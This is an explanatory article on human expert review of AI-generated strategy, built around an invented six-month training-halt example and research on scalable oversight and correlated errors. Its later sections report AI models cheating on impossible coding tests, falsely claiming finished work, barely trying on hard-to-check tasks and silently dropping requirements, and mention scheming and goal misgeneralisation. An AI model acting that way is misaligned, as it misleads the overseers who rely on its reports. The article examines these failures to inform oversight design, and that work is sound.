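# Human expert review of AI-generated strategy, and how it fails

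## What it means for experts to review an AI's strategy

Expert review of AI-generated strategy is a proposed safeguard in which a government, company or international body asks an AI system what it should do, and a group of scientists, philosophers and ethicists assesses the recommendation before anyone acts on it. The idea borrows from scientific advisory panels, peer review and the committees that approve experiments on human subjects. Officials already use language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text and produce text in reply), but often for much more modest jobs than advising on what a country should do. British officials, for instance, have used a tool called Redbox to streamline the work of ministers' offices, according to *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025).

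A *strategic output* is a plan or recommendation from an AI system about what an institution should do, with the reasons for it. The definition includes the reasons because a bare "yes, do it" would leave experts very little to examine. In *panel review*, a group of human experts assesses a strategic output before anyone acts on it. A *governing decision* is one that a government, company board or international body makes and that binds other people.

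Panel review differs from the more familiar check in which a person approves an AI agent's actions one at a time. The agent stops before it deletes a folder or sends a payment, for example, and the person clicks yes or no. Each action is small, that person makes the decision, and the result usually shows within minutes. Experts on a panel review a whole course of action that other people would carry out over months, and they normally don't make the decision. They may also never learn whether they were right, because if a government follows a plan and no disaster comes, nobody can observe what would have happened without the plan.

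### The six-month halt

Suppose a government asks an AI system whether it should order a six-month halt to the training of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The system recommends the halt. In this invented case, its answer contains four claims:

- A factual claim: three companies in the country are now training models larger than any they have released.
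- A forecast: without a halt, there is a 30 per cent chance that within eighteen months one of these models will be able to design its own successor with no human involvement.
- A causal claim: six months would lower the danger, because inspectors would use the time to build tests for such models and the companies would not move their training abroad.
- A value judgement: the lower danger is worth the lost revenue and the delay to medical research.

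The recommendation depends on all four claims. The halt would fail if the companies moved to another country, even if the fact and the forecast were correct. A government that puts more weight on medical research could accept every claim except the value judgement and reasonably refuse the halt. Experts also can't review the claims in the same way. Counting the companies is close to a crisp task, which has clear criteria for success on which experts reliably agree, while weighing the danger against medical research is a fuzzy task, on which reasonable experts may disagree.

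### From question to decision

The process starts before the system produces anything, because officials choose the question and the documents that go with it. By asking about a six-month halt, they have already set aside a three-month halt and a licensing scheme, and a panel that receives only the answer may not notice. The way a model reads the documents also shapes the evidence on which a government then acts. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes a test by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, who used a language model in four different ways to analyse 63 United Nations texts. They found no technical criterion for preferring one way over another, so people had to choose.

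The system then gives the reviewers a written recommendation with its reasons and perhaps its sources. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes a comparable division of labour among AI systems in *The open agency model*. Some models generate many plans, others criticise the plans and help to select among them, and others carry out the chosen one. Because plans pass from one component to the next, they must be in a form the next one can interpret, and people may be able to read them too. This helps a review panel, but the help is limited because the written reasons for a halt may not be what produced the recommendation.

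The reviewers then examine the answer by looking up the sources, redoing the calculations and asking the system further questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work in a proposed system. The system would first summarize its explanation. A person or another AI could then ask it to justify each argument, much as scientists do in peer review.

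The panel may endorse the halt, propose changes, reject it, or report that it cannot judge, and it may or may not attach its reasons and any dissent. A cabinet or a board then makes the governing decision, usually with far less time than the panel had. Much of the detail behind the verdict can be lost at this stage. "The panel endorses the halt" might mean that seven people checked all four claims, or that they confirmed the number of companies and took the rest on trust.

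### Deference and independent judgement

*Deference* means accepting the machine's conclusion because the machine reached it, rather than because one has judged the reasons. A reviewer defers if she reads the 30 per cent forecast, has no way to rebuild it, and signs because she remembers that the system's earlier forecasts did well. A colleague who works out his own figure from public records of past models, gets 25 per cent, and also signs has not deferred, although their signatures look the same on the verdict.

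An *independent judgement* is one whose errors do not come from the machine's errors or from those of other reviewers. Suppose the colleague took his records from a table that the system had compiled, and the table leaves out two important models. He has thought hard and has accepted nobody's conclusion, but his judgement is not independent, because his figure is off for the same reason as the machine's. A reviewer who settles on 25 per cent because the most eminent person on the panel mentioned that number is not judging independently either.

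Deference can still be reasonable. Patients defer to surgeons, and a panel could defer to the AI on the forecast while judging everything else for itself (partial rather than full deference). But a government needs to know how much its panel deferred. If it believes it has seven independent opinions when all seven experts have simply adopted the AI's, it will be more confident in the strategy without having gained any information.

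### Why people propose review

An AI system may have taken in more of the relevant evidence than any official or panel member, which is a good reason to ask for its advice. That advice needs checking because nobody has yet shown that such a system has the aims its developers intended, or that its answers on matters of this kind are reliable. Bengio and colleagues say that no one has yet found a way to give an AI agent goals that reliably keep it from misbehaving. They distinguish two kinds of failure. In *goal misspecification*, people state a goal that can be read in several ways, and the system pursues a reading they did not intend. For example, an adviser instructed only to keep the public safe might recommend a halt with harmful effects that officials never thought to forbid. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and testing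 but departs from it in use, so good advice in a hundred trial runs would not rule it out.

A more ordinary worry is that the adviser's developer may well be one of the companies that the halt would stop. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, an essay otherwise hopeful about such systems, Goldhaber concedes that many developers would have a strong incentive to push subtly against concern about catastrophic risk.

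A panel of experts can gain the most from an AI that knows things they don't, but those are the things they are least able to verify.

### Who wants AI advisers, and what they expect

Some people who work on forecasting hope for "AI intellectuals", software that would do the work of a good policy analyst or essayist on large questions and earn trust through a record of sound judgement. They expect early versions to be mediocre but useful, and think institutions might well ignore the better ones, as institutions often ignore good human forecasts now.

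Goldhaber expects much more. He writes about the *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capability that might follow once AI systems can design better AI systems. His argument has three conditions: people trust AI advisers, the advisers use reliable methods for finding the truth, and they share enough of those methods for different advisers and people to trust one another's reasoning. If these conditions hold and an intelligence explosion is dangerous, the advisers will tell everyone so at once, and humanity can coordinate on a response. In one of his two scenarios, members of the public discover that they all share the same considered view, and their agreement stops the race. In the other, every government receives good advice on the strategic game it is playing and knows that its rivals do too.

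Goldhaber insists that nobody should build the advisers to favour a halt, because people would stop trusting them once someone fixed the answer in advance. His case resembles the six-month example and has a similar weakness. He assumes that the advisers will produce good answers, then concedes that it might be too hard to validate that the advice is wise and accurate. A government that receives a recommendation to halt faces the same validation problem, and it cannot simply assume that the advice is good.

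Scientist AI, the system that Bengio and colleagues want to build, would avoid some of the trouble by having no goals. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities attached. They list three main uses: helping scientists, blocking dangerous actions by other AI systems, and assisting research on safer AI. Advising cabinets is not among them, but a government could split the halt question into parts. The system might supply the fact, the forecast and the causal estimate, leaving the value judgement to people. The questions would need careful wording because advice that a cabinet follows influences events. To prevent forecasts from steering events, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about a world in which the system does not exist or has no influence. For now, Scientist AI is a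 research plan, so no panel can test whether it would work as intended.

Some philosophers have also been willing to hand the value judgement to AI. *AI as IA* (2025) discusses a proposal by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for a moral adviser that would be better informed than any human moral expert people trust. The same work anticipates separate superintelligent advisers on prudence, and people would balance the advice from each. These proposals are for individuals who want to choose better. An individual who follows bad moral advice from a machine is mostly binding herself, but a government's decisions bind everyone it governs.

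The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the United Arab Emirates Cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. In September 2026 the Cabinet approved a larger system with 32 specialised AI advisers. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter before the Cabinet and present recommendations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Speed is a large part of the attraction. That November the Cabinet approved a strategy that aims to cut the time needed to develop strategies by at least half, as WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reported. The Dubai account mentions no panel of outside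 experts. A council does review strategies from federal bodies and make recommendations to the Cabinet, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026), but its members are ministers, and one of its jobs is to expand the use of AI.

### Human bodies that already review advice

Scientific advisory panels are the most prominent precedent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for the world's governments, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) sees merit in a similar process for AI, because involving member states deeply helps give scientific conclusions political legitimacy. But each report could take several years, and a rule that favours peer-reviewed research would exclude the most current information, which AI companies hold privately. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific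 Panel on AI*, likewise treat the design of the United Nations' panel as a matter of balancing rigour and legitimacy. Reviewers of the six-month halt would need the companies' private information within weeks, so they could learn more from how the IPCC gains authority than from its procedure.

Company ethics boards are smaller and closer to the decisions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines one as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. The powers of these boards vary a lot. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, while Microsoft's AETHER committee only advises the company's leaders. DeepMind's review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes.

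An advisory board can fail because of who sits on it or because the company bypasses it. Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, met strong resistance over some of the members it had picked, and shut the council down a week after the announcement, before the quality of its judgement could matter. Axon, which makes tasers, had a board with capable members for three years, then announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting it first. Nine of the eleven members resigned. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly because they rely on the board, which is worst when the board can manage only a quick check. An AI adviser gives officials another reason to be less thorough, since they can assume that the AI and the panel will catch each other's mistakes.

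### Whether such a panel exists

As of late November 2026, no government, company or international body appears to run a standing panel of human experts that reviews AI-generated strategy before a governing decision. Some bodies come close, such as the British government's Responsible AI Advisory Panel, a pilot that first met in March 2026 and brings in outsiders from industry, universities and civil society. *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, by its chair (Tennison, 2026), describes advice on AI products, on ministers' strategic challenges such as procurement, and on good practice across the public sector. The panel advises people about AI but does not judge plans written by AI. It has already seen how hard it is to evaluate language models' output, even for public services, when a public body has no set of queries with known good answers, and strategy has fewer such queries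 than public services do.

Researchers have built partial substitutes for expert review. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) presents a method that searches for promising policy options and weighs harm reduction against public opinion and experts' estimates of cost. The experts supply those estimates but don't judge the resulting options. *GPS-Bench* (2026) is more like a panel review, but its panel consists of five language models acting as an economist, a lawyer and specialists in security, safety and politics. They chose among candidate measures on 15 policy problems, and an automated policy simulator's rankings mostly agreed with the plurality. The paper acknowledges that no human study has tested whether the simulator's rankings track human judgement.

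The nearest real case comes from South Africa, which appointed an independent panel only after withdrawing its draft national AI policy. The Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. Within two weeks the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because at least six of its 67 references pointed to articles or journals that did not exist. *South Africa Appoints Independent Panel to Rebuild Draft AI Policy* reports that journal editors confirmed to News24 that they had never published the articles. Malatsi told parliament that his department had noticed nothing until the press reports, according to TimesLIVE's *Malatsi unveils panel to guide AI policy redraft after ‘hallucination’* (2026). Confirming that a cited article exists is among the easiest checks a reviewer can make, yet neither the department nor the Cabinet caught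 the false references.

Malatsi then appointed seven unpaid experts in AI research, law, governance and cybersecurity, chaired by Benjamin Rosman of Wits University. The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset* quotes the department calling their mandate "strictly advisory but far-reaching": they assess the withdrawn draft, identify its weaknesses, find credible sources to replace the false ones, and give final opinions before the Cabinet signs off. This is only partly a case of experts reviewing an AI's strategy, because officials had used a language model carelessly while drafting, most plausibly for the references, and had not asked it what the country should do. TechCentral's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* reported an official saying in July that the policy's principles and vision remained intact, so the scandal is little evidence of whether the strategy itself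 was good.

Much of the process was outside the panel's control. In an interview relayed in November by Head Topics' *Expert Panel Warns AI Will Cost Many Jobs*, Rosman described a deliberately light procedure of a few formal meetings, individual sessions with the government's drafting team, a couple of rounds of written comments and some email. Five days before the redraft was due to reach the minister, he had not yet seen how the drafters would combine the panel's ideas. He said the government can ignore the advice and members can publicly criticise whatever they saw. The panel had no firm verdict on job losses, one of the largest questions before it. Rosman expects AI to cost the country "ridiculous numbers of jobs", in the words of the original interview, van Rooyen's *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair* (2026), but he thinks the evidence is still too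 thin for the policy to address those losses fully.

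## Which parts of a strategy reviewers can check

The easiest part of the six-month halt strategy to check is its factual claim that three companies are now training models larger than any they have released. Inspectors can go through the companies' records, chip orders and electricity bills. The panel would first have to settle what "larger" means, because a model can take far more computing power to train than its predecessor without having more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It would also need access that only the government can obtain. With an agreed definition and that access, experts who disagree about everything else should arrive at the same number.

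Reviewers can't confirm by inspection the forecast of a 30 per cent chance that a model will be able to design its own successor within eighteen months. If no model can do so by then, that won't show the forecast was wrong, because the system gave that outcome a 70 per cent chance. Reviewers can check the system's forecasting record. Of all the past events to which it gave a 30 per cent chance, about three in ten should have happened. A short record is weak evidence, though. If the system's figures are accurate, between one and five of ten such events will happen about 92 per cent of the time. If its "30 per cent" events really happen half the time, the count will still fall in that range about 62 per cent of the time. The old forecasts also need to resemble the new one, and a good record on elections may mean little for forecasts about AI designing AI. Worse, the forecast assumes no halt,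 so if the government orders one, the forecast that matters most to the decision will never enter the record.

The causal claim is that inspectors could build useful tests within six months and that companies would not move their training abroad. A government could test the first part by giving a team an older model with a known dangerous ability and timing how long they take to build a test that finds it, though the experiment would use a weaker model. For the second part, reviewers can study what firms did when other rules tightened and how long a data centre takes to build. They can't test it by experiment, because no government can run the halt twice on the same companies.

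A formal proof gives reviewers only limited help. Suppose the system backs its causal claim with a mathematical model in which no company gains by moving. A mathematician can check the proof line by line and be certain that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. She still won't know whether real companies resemble those in the model, which might assume that owners care only about costs.

The remaining part is the value judgement. Reviewers can correct the system's figure for lost revenue and ask whether it gave medical research the same weight in its other advice. After that, they can only think about the judgement and argue over it.

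### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts tasks by how well people can judge the results. It is about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. One leading proposal is to hand more and more of this research to AI agents. People would then have to judge the agents' findings and decide whether the next model is safe to release, much like a panel that judges a strategy.

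Crisp tasks include proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks include working out what a research paper implies. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Nobody can write down exact rules for what counts as a picture of a bus, yet almost anyone can recognize one. A fuzzy task becomes *hard to supervise* when human judgement of the results is systematically flawed, so that people's approval doesn't show that an answer is correct. A larger panel of reviewers helps if their mistakes are random, because many of the mistakes cancel out, but if the reviewers all lean the same way, adding more of them only makes the panel more confident in the wrong answer.

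Nineteenth-century physicists were as well qualified as anyone to judge theories of light, yet they widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through a medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues consider this typical. They think science has progressed despite a lot of poor individual judgement because researchers keep testing one another's ideas and discarding the ones that fail. This works well in physics but less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify with much confidence.

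In the halt example, the causal claim is probably hard to supervise, because there have been no earlier halts from which experts could discover their own biases. The forecast is hard to classify, because the criterion for success is fairly clear but nobody can apply it until eighteen months after the decision. The value judgement is fuzzy, and whether it is also hard to supervise depends on whether it has a correct answer that people could miss, which philosophers disagree about.

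Even a crisp task can involve fuzzy choices. When AI agents search another model for dangerous behaviour, they have to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what they find. Counting the companies "now training" a model similarly requires deciding whether a subsidiary counts separately and whether to include a company that paused last week. One system could report three companies and another two, both after making defensible choices, and a reviewer who receives only the total would have no reason to ask about those choices.

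### How reviewed work can still be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI's work can be unsafe to rely on even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone and competent people have reviewed it. They set aside *scheming*, in which a system covertly pursues a hidden objective, and assume that the agents are not sabotaging anything. They still expect the agents to produce research that looks compelling but contains serious errors nobody has noticed.

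One reason is that AI systems make unfamiliar kinds of mistake. Reviewers know from long experience the mistakes people make, such as misplacing a decimal point or favouring a pet theory, and they look for those. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test may then see the name and learn that it is being watched. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer would be unlikely to look for it. The system could make a similar mistake in the halt plan by having inspectors publish every draft test online for comment, so that companies' models train on the questions before they face them. An economist checking the relocation costs could easily miss it.

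A second reason is that some arguments may be too difficult for people to follow. The 30 per cent forecast might rest on patterns that the system has picked up across millions of documents, or on concepts that no human field uses. The system could be right and still be unable to give reviewers anything they could examine. The panel would then have to either reject a possibly excellent forecast or defer to it.

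AI systems' errors are also likely to be correlated. Copies of one model share parameters and training data, so a ministry that asks ten copies to check a plan may get ten agreements that provide little more evidence than one. Training for human approval makes matters worse, because the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

People often tolerate undetected errors because someone finds and fixes them later. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment differs from most research in this respect, because if a mistaken safety assessment leads a company to release a dangerous model, people may discover the mistake too late. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that a researcher at the same institute wrote for colleagues, describes the underlying difficulty as a frequent trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving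 a new drug to a patient is very informative but could kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe, but a drug that works there may not work in people.

Governments face the same trade-off. Officials could simulate the halt on a computer, which is safe but tells them little about real companies. They could ask one company to pause for two weeks, which would tell them more, though a company that volunteers may not behave like one that resents the order. Or they could impose the full halt and learn directly, but risk all the harm it could do. Many strategies are safer to try because a government can start small or change course. It can try a licensing scheme in one region, or lift a halt after a month if companies start to leave. So the argument applies fully only to strategies that a government can't reverse, or whose failure would be a disaster, and those are the ones for which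 it would most want a panel.

The paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own, but it cites developers' evaluations from earlier in 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29 per cent of samples to have finished. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* adds that AI systems seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, which are closer to strategy. But people noticed these failures, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Counting detected errors doesn't show how many go undetected, so the paper proposes that one team hide errors in a body of research while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Until someone does this with strategies, it is reasonable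 to believe that undetected errors exist, but not to claim to know how common they are.

### Five findings and one assumption

Reviewers can combine sound findings into a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that a new model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if they all assume the same theory of how such models behave, and that theory is false, none of them is good evidence and the risk is much higher than it seemed.

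The effect is larger than most people would guess. Suppose a panel begins undecided about whether the halt would lower the danger, so the odds are even, or 1 to 1. The system then supplies five findings: a history of how firms reacted to earlier bans, a survey of engineers, an estimate of how long it takes to build a data centre abroad, a model of relocation costs and a simulated negotiation. Each finding is three times as likely to come out in the plan's favour if the plan would work as it is if the plan would fail. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells the panel to multiply the odds by 3 for each independent finding:

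1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

Odds of 243 to 1 are a probability of 243/244, or 99.6 per cent. Few cabinets ever get to act on anything so certain.

Now suppose that all five findings depend on the assumption that companies can't rent enough computing power in other countries, and that this assumption alone determines all five results. Once the first finding supports the plan, the other four must too, so they add no evidence. The odds are then 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. The chance that the plan fails has risen from 0.4 per cent to 25 per cent, 61 times as high, and a reviewer who checked each finding separately would have found no mistake. If the findings depend on two separate assumptions, the odds are 9 to 1 (90 per cent), and with three they are 27 to 1 (about 96 per cent).

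A panel will rarely know which of these situations it is in. It might think that the findings are very probably independent, with a 10 per cent chance that they all share the one assumption. It would be tempting to take a weighted average of 99.6 and 75, which gives about 97 per cent. That is much too high. To see why, suppose that any one finding has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the plan if the plan would work and a 20 per cent chance if it would fail, which keeps the ratio at 3 to 1. The chance that all five favour the plan is then:

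- if the plan would work: 0.9 × 0.6⁵ + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.130
- if the plan would fail: 0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.020

The odds are about 6.4 to 1, so the panel should be about 86 per cent confident. Five independent findings would all favour a bad plan about one time in 3,000, while five findings with a shared assumption would do so one time in five. Unanimous support is therefore a reason to suspect a shared assumption. In this example, it should raise the panel's estimate of the probability of a shared assumption from 10 per cent to 53 per cent.

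These numbers are invented, and real findings will overlap in messier ways. They may overlap because one AI model produced all five, because everyone in the field uses the same data or method, or because the reviewers share a bias about which evidence is impressive. Comparing the findings two at a time won't always reveal the overlap. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, the statements "the first coin is heads," "the second coin is heads," and "the coins match" are independent in pairs, but knowing whether any two are true determines whether the third is.

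The overlap can also change suddenly. If engineers learn to train a frontier model across many small sites, every finding based on the assumption that training needs large data centres will stop being valid at once.

A panel could reduce the problem by relying on a few of the most important findings. But if the AI chooses those findings, the panel is trusting its judgement about what matters. Bowkis and colleagues also mention the Bayesian belief network, a technique from safety engineering that maps which pieces of evidence depend on which. The map would help with dependencies reviewers already know about, but it can't show an assumption that nobody has noticed.

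The same difficulty limits the most obvious approach to a complicated strategy, which is to break it into smaller questions. This is a common form of *scalable oversight*, methods meant to let weaker judges assess the work of more capable systems. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up a task is useful as long as each smaller question is easier to judge than the whole. But they say that some of the smaller questions will still depend on judgements that experts disagree about, and that existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties overlap. The four claims in the halt example have this problem. If the system has overestimated how fast AI is improving, its 30 per cent forecast is too high, and so is its estimate of how much danger the halt would remove.

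### Empirical work and conceptual work

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more optimistic, based on how well people have judged different kinds of work in the past. Some work can be measured numerically, such as improving how accurately a model predicts text. Ordinary science requires more judgment, since researchers have to decide whether an experiment was interesting and what the result means, but biologists and physicists have a good record of reaching agreement and making progress. Carlsmith attributes this to experiments, which test theories against the world, and to formal methods such as mathematical proof.

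He calls the remaining work *conceptual research*. Reviewers can't rely on experiments or proofs here, so they have to think about the question, argue about it and come to a view. His examples are philosophy, thinking about the future, some kinds of political debate and, within alignment, developing overall strategies. Because disagreements about this work are so widespread and persistent, he thinks people are comparatively bad at judging it.

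Carlsmith classifies research by how people can test its ideas, however much abstract thought went into producing them. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in his sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. A forecast about AI does count as conceptual, even though it has a true answer, because the answer isn't available when reviewers need it. By this standard, most of the interesting parts of the halt recommendation are conceptual.

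He is optimistic because he thinks people can start with empirical research, which they can evaluate. If AI systems can do it well, people can use a great deal of it to improve how they evaluate everything else. The research could help reviewers examine either an answer itself or whatever produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still check who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. People usually have decent evidence that a human colleague is trying to get things right. They have much less such evidence about an AI, and empirical research could supply some.

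For example, researchers could train a system only on the easiest physics problems, test it on somewhat harder ones, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on problems too hard for them to check. They could withhold recent results in a difficult field from an AI's training, then see whether people outside the field can use the AI to reach the same results. They could also train a system only on material up to a certain date and ask it to forecast what came next. Carlsmith also suggests building small simulated societies. Researchers could change a policy in the simulation, run it forward, and use the outcome to test both the AI's advice and the people who judged it.

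These are good ideas, and a government that wants an AI adviser should pay for some of them, but they become less informative as they get closer to testing actual strategy. Suppose officials take a system whose training data stop in early 2024 and ask it what a government should have done about AI that year. They can compare its forecasts with events, but they can check its advice this way only if the government happened to follow it, because there is no record of how other policies would have turned out. A simulated society lets reviewers run two policies from the same starting point, but it only shows how simulated people and firms behave. If its designers assumed that companies won't relocate, the halt will succeed in the simulation even if real companies would leave.

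Strategy also produces results slowly. Carlsmith notes that a business strategy is eventually tested by whether it makes money, but that it is hard to train AI systems on outcomes that are so slow and so few. Outcomes are even slower and fewer in national strategy. A company may try several strategies in ten years, while a country might face the question of a halt once. When the result arrives, an election, a recession or a new kind of chip may have affected it more than the plan did. A panel could build up a useful record of an adviser's smaller predictions, such as how many inspectors a ministry will manage to hire by March. It would then have to hope that an adviser with good judgement about hiring also has good judgement about halts. The method used in the physics experiment could test this, but only where someone can mark the harder questions.

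Carlsmith does find some agreement within conceptual work. Analytic philosophers often agree about which arguments are good and which objections are forceful, even when they disagree about the answers to the big questions. A panel might likewise agree that the case for the halt is well argued and that its treatment of relocation is weak. Those judgments would be useful, but the halt could still be a bad policy even if the case for it is well argued.

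### Whether checking is easier than producing

Any review rests on the hope that people can recognise a good answer they couldn't have produced. Jan Leike (2023), who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defends this hope in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He observes that a spectator can tell who is winning a match without being able to play, and a customer can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. Programmers often miss bugs, but if someone points to a line of code and names an input that breaks it, they can confirm the bug quickly. Most computer scientists believe a formal version of this idea, which is that for some problems people can verify a proposed solution quickly although no fast method of finding one exists. For example, it may take days to find a timetable without clashes for a large school, but minutes to check it.

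Leike claims that this also holds for academic research, including alignment research. He has some evidence that assistance helps. In an experiment with text summaries, people who received critiques written by a language model found more flaws than people who didn't, although he described the effect as still rather subtle. He also accepts some exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is real.

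In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) doubts that people can get much from work they don't understand. He starts from a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that it must be possible in principle. Wentworth thinks that people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in this client's position. They wouldn't know what to ask for or which requests make sense, and a better expert doesn't help a client who can't tell experts from charlatans. Most importantly, the client doesn't realise that anything has gone wrong, so they can't use the usual remedy of trying something, seeing what fails and fixing it.

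Officials might ask an AI system for a plan to halt all dangerous research without affecting any medical research or costing anything. A system trained to be helpful might drop one of these three demands without saying so and still present its plan confidently. The officials would be pleased, and they might not learn which demand it dropped until after the halt began.

In a long reply to Wentworth, a reader argues that it is easier to understand an idea than to invent it, so even a client with limited knowledge can gain something. If this were mostly false, the reader says, open debate would be useless, and someone who had solved alignment would be no more persuasive than someone who hadn't. This seems right within limits. One could add that ignorant officials would also write bad plans without AI, so Wentworth's argument is not a reason for them to do the work alone. But the reader adds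 that people would have to move one step at a time, reflect on each proposal at length, and have strong protections against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. A reckless organisation could also consult its own AI and carry on with reckless plans.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "checking" as one activity. Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually easy, but confirming that no flaws remain can be harder than producing the work. Leike concedes that even if a person can verify each bug an AI assistant finds in code, the assistant may have missed others. Similarly, the panel can send someone to look if a critic says that a fourth company is training a giant model in a rented warehouse, but it learns very little about whether a fourth company exists if nobody mentions one.

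Leike's everyday examples also produce clear results quickly, which strategy does not. The match ends with a score, and the customer soon finds out whether the phone works. He was much less confident about government. He asked whether people have a good system for figuring out which economic policy is good, and answered that he didn't know. Yet governments have centuries of experience and a great deal of data on economic policy, whereas they have no experience of halting the training of frontier models.

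So Leike is right about the number of companies and the arithmetic, and Wentworth is closer to the truth about the causal claim and the final verdict. A panel can still help. Wentworth's preferred solution is a client who understands the subject, and he expects even partial understanding to make failures less likely. An economist who has studied how data centres move between countries will catch errors in the halt plan that a cabinet would miss, even though she has never seen a halt either.

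## What scientists, philosophers and ethicists can each judge

An economist who has studied data centres can judge whether companies would move their training abroad, but has no special skill in judging whether a reduction in danger is worth a delay to medical research. This is the usual reason for putting several disciplines on one panel. The reasoning depends on each discipline having a standard for judging its share of the strategy, and on its members applying that standard in roughly the same way. The evidence on both points is thin and comes mostly from work outside strategy.

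### Scientists

In the halt example, scientists (including economists and engineers) can judge the number of companies, the data behind the forecast and the causal claim. They ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion. To find out, they check whether the data are suitable, whether the test would have come out differently if the claim were false, and whether someone has already done the work.

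Some of the most direct evidence on how scientists judge open-ended AI work comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main research questions from two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, before either paper was public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model that works on tables have changed in character. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own paper on each question, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and computing power for experiments. People who had worked on the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

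The agents handled nearly all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still gave one paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). A second run on the tables question, with a different model and different software, had many of the same faults.

On the tables question, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also thought the paper added nothing to what two earlier groups had done. On the personas question, David Africa objected that the five main traits looked hand-picked and that one of the measures might be circular.

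A general reviewer would have noticed the bad writing, which Africa and Nguyen both complained about. But the reviewer would also have seen a long series of experiments, many robustness checks and a frankly reported negative result, which are normally signs of careful work. To see what was wrong, the reviewer would have needed to know which traits a serious study has to cover, or how many promising signals the agent had never tried. Africa and Nguyen had spent months on these questions themselves.

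However, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. One noted that failure with six hand-designed statistics does not show that nothing would help, which is essentially Nguyen's complaint. But the automated reviews listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. So the experts' main advantage was knowing which objections mattered. A panel needs the same judgment, because a strategic output may come with a long and honest list of its own limitations. If the fourteenth item is that companies might leave the country, somebody has to recognize that this would make the plan fail.

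The study has serious limits. It covers two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The reviewers were also co-authors of the study, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Because both papers were poor, the study shows that specialists can reject poor AI work, but not whether they can tell excellent work from work that only looks excellent, which would be much harder for a panel.

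The reviewers' greatest advantage is also hard to reproduce for strategy, since no expert has spent months running a halt. Some panel members could at least work out their own answer before reading the AI's.

Ordinary scientific reviewers agree with each other only moderately, even about human work. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees separately reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

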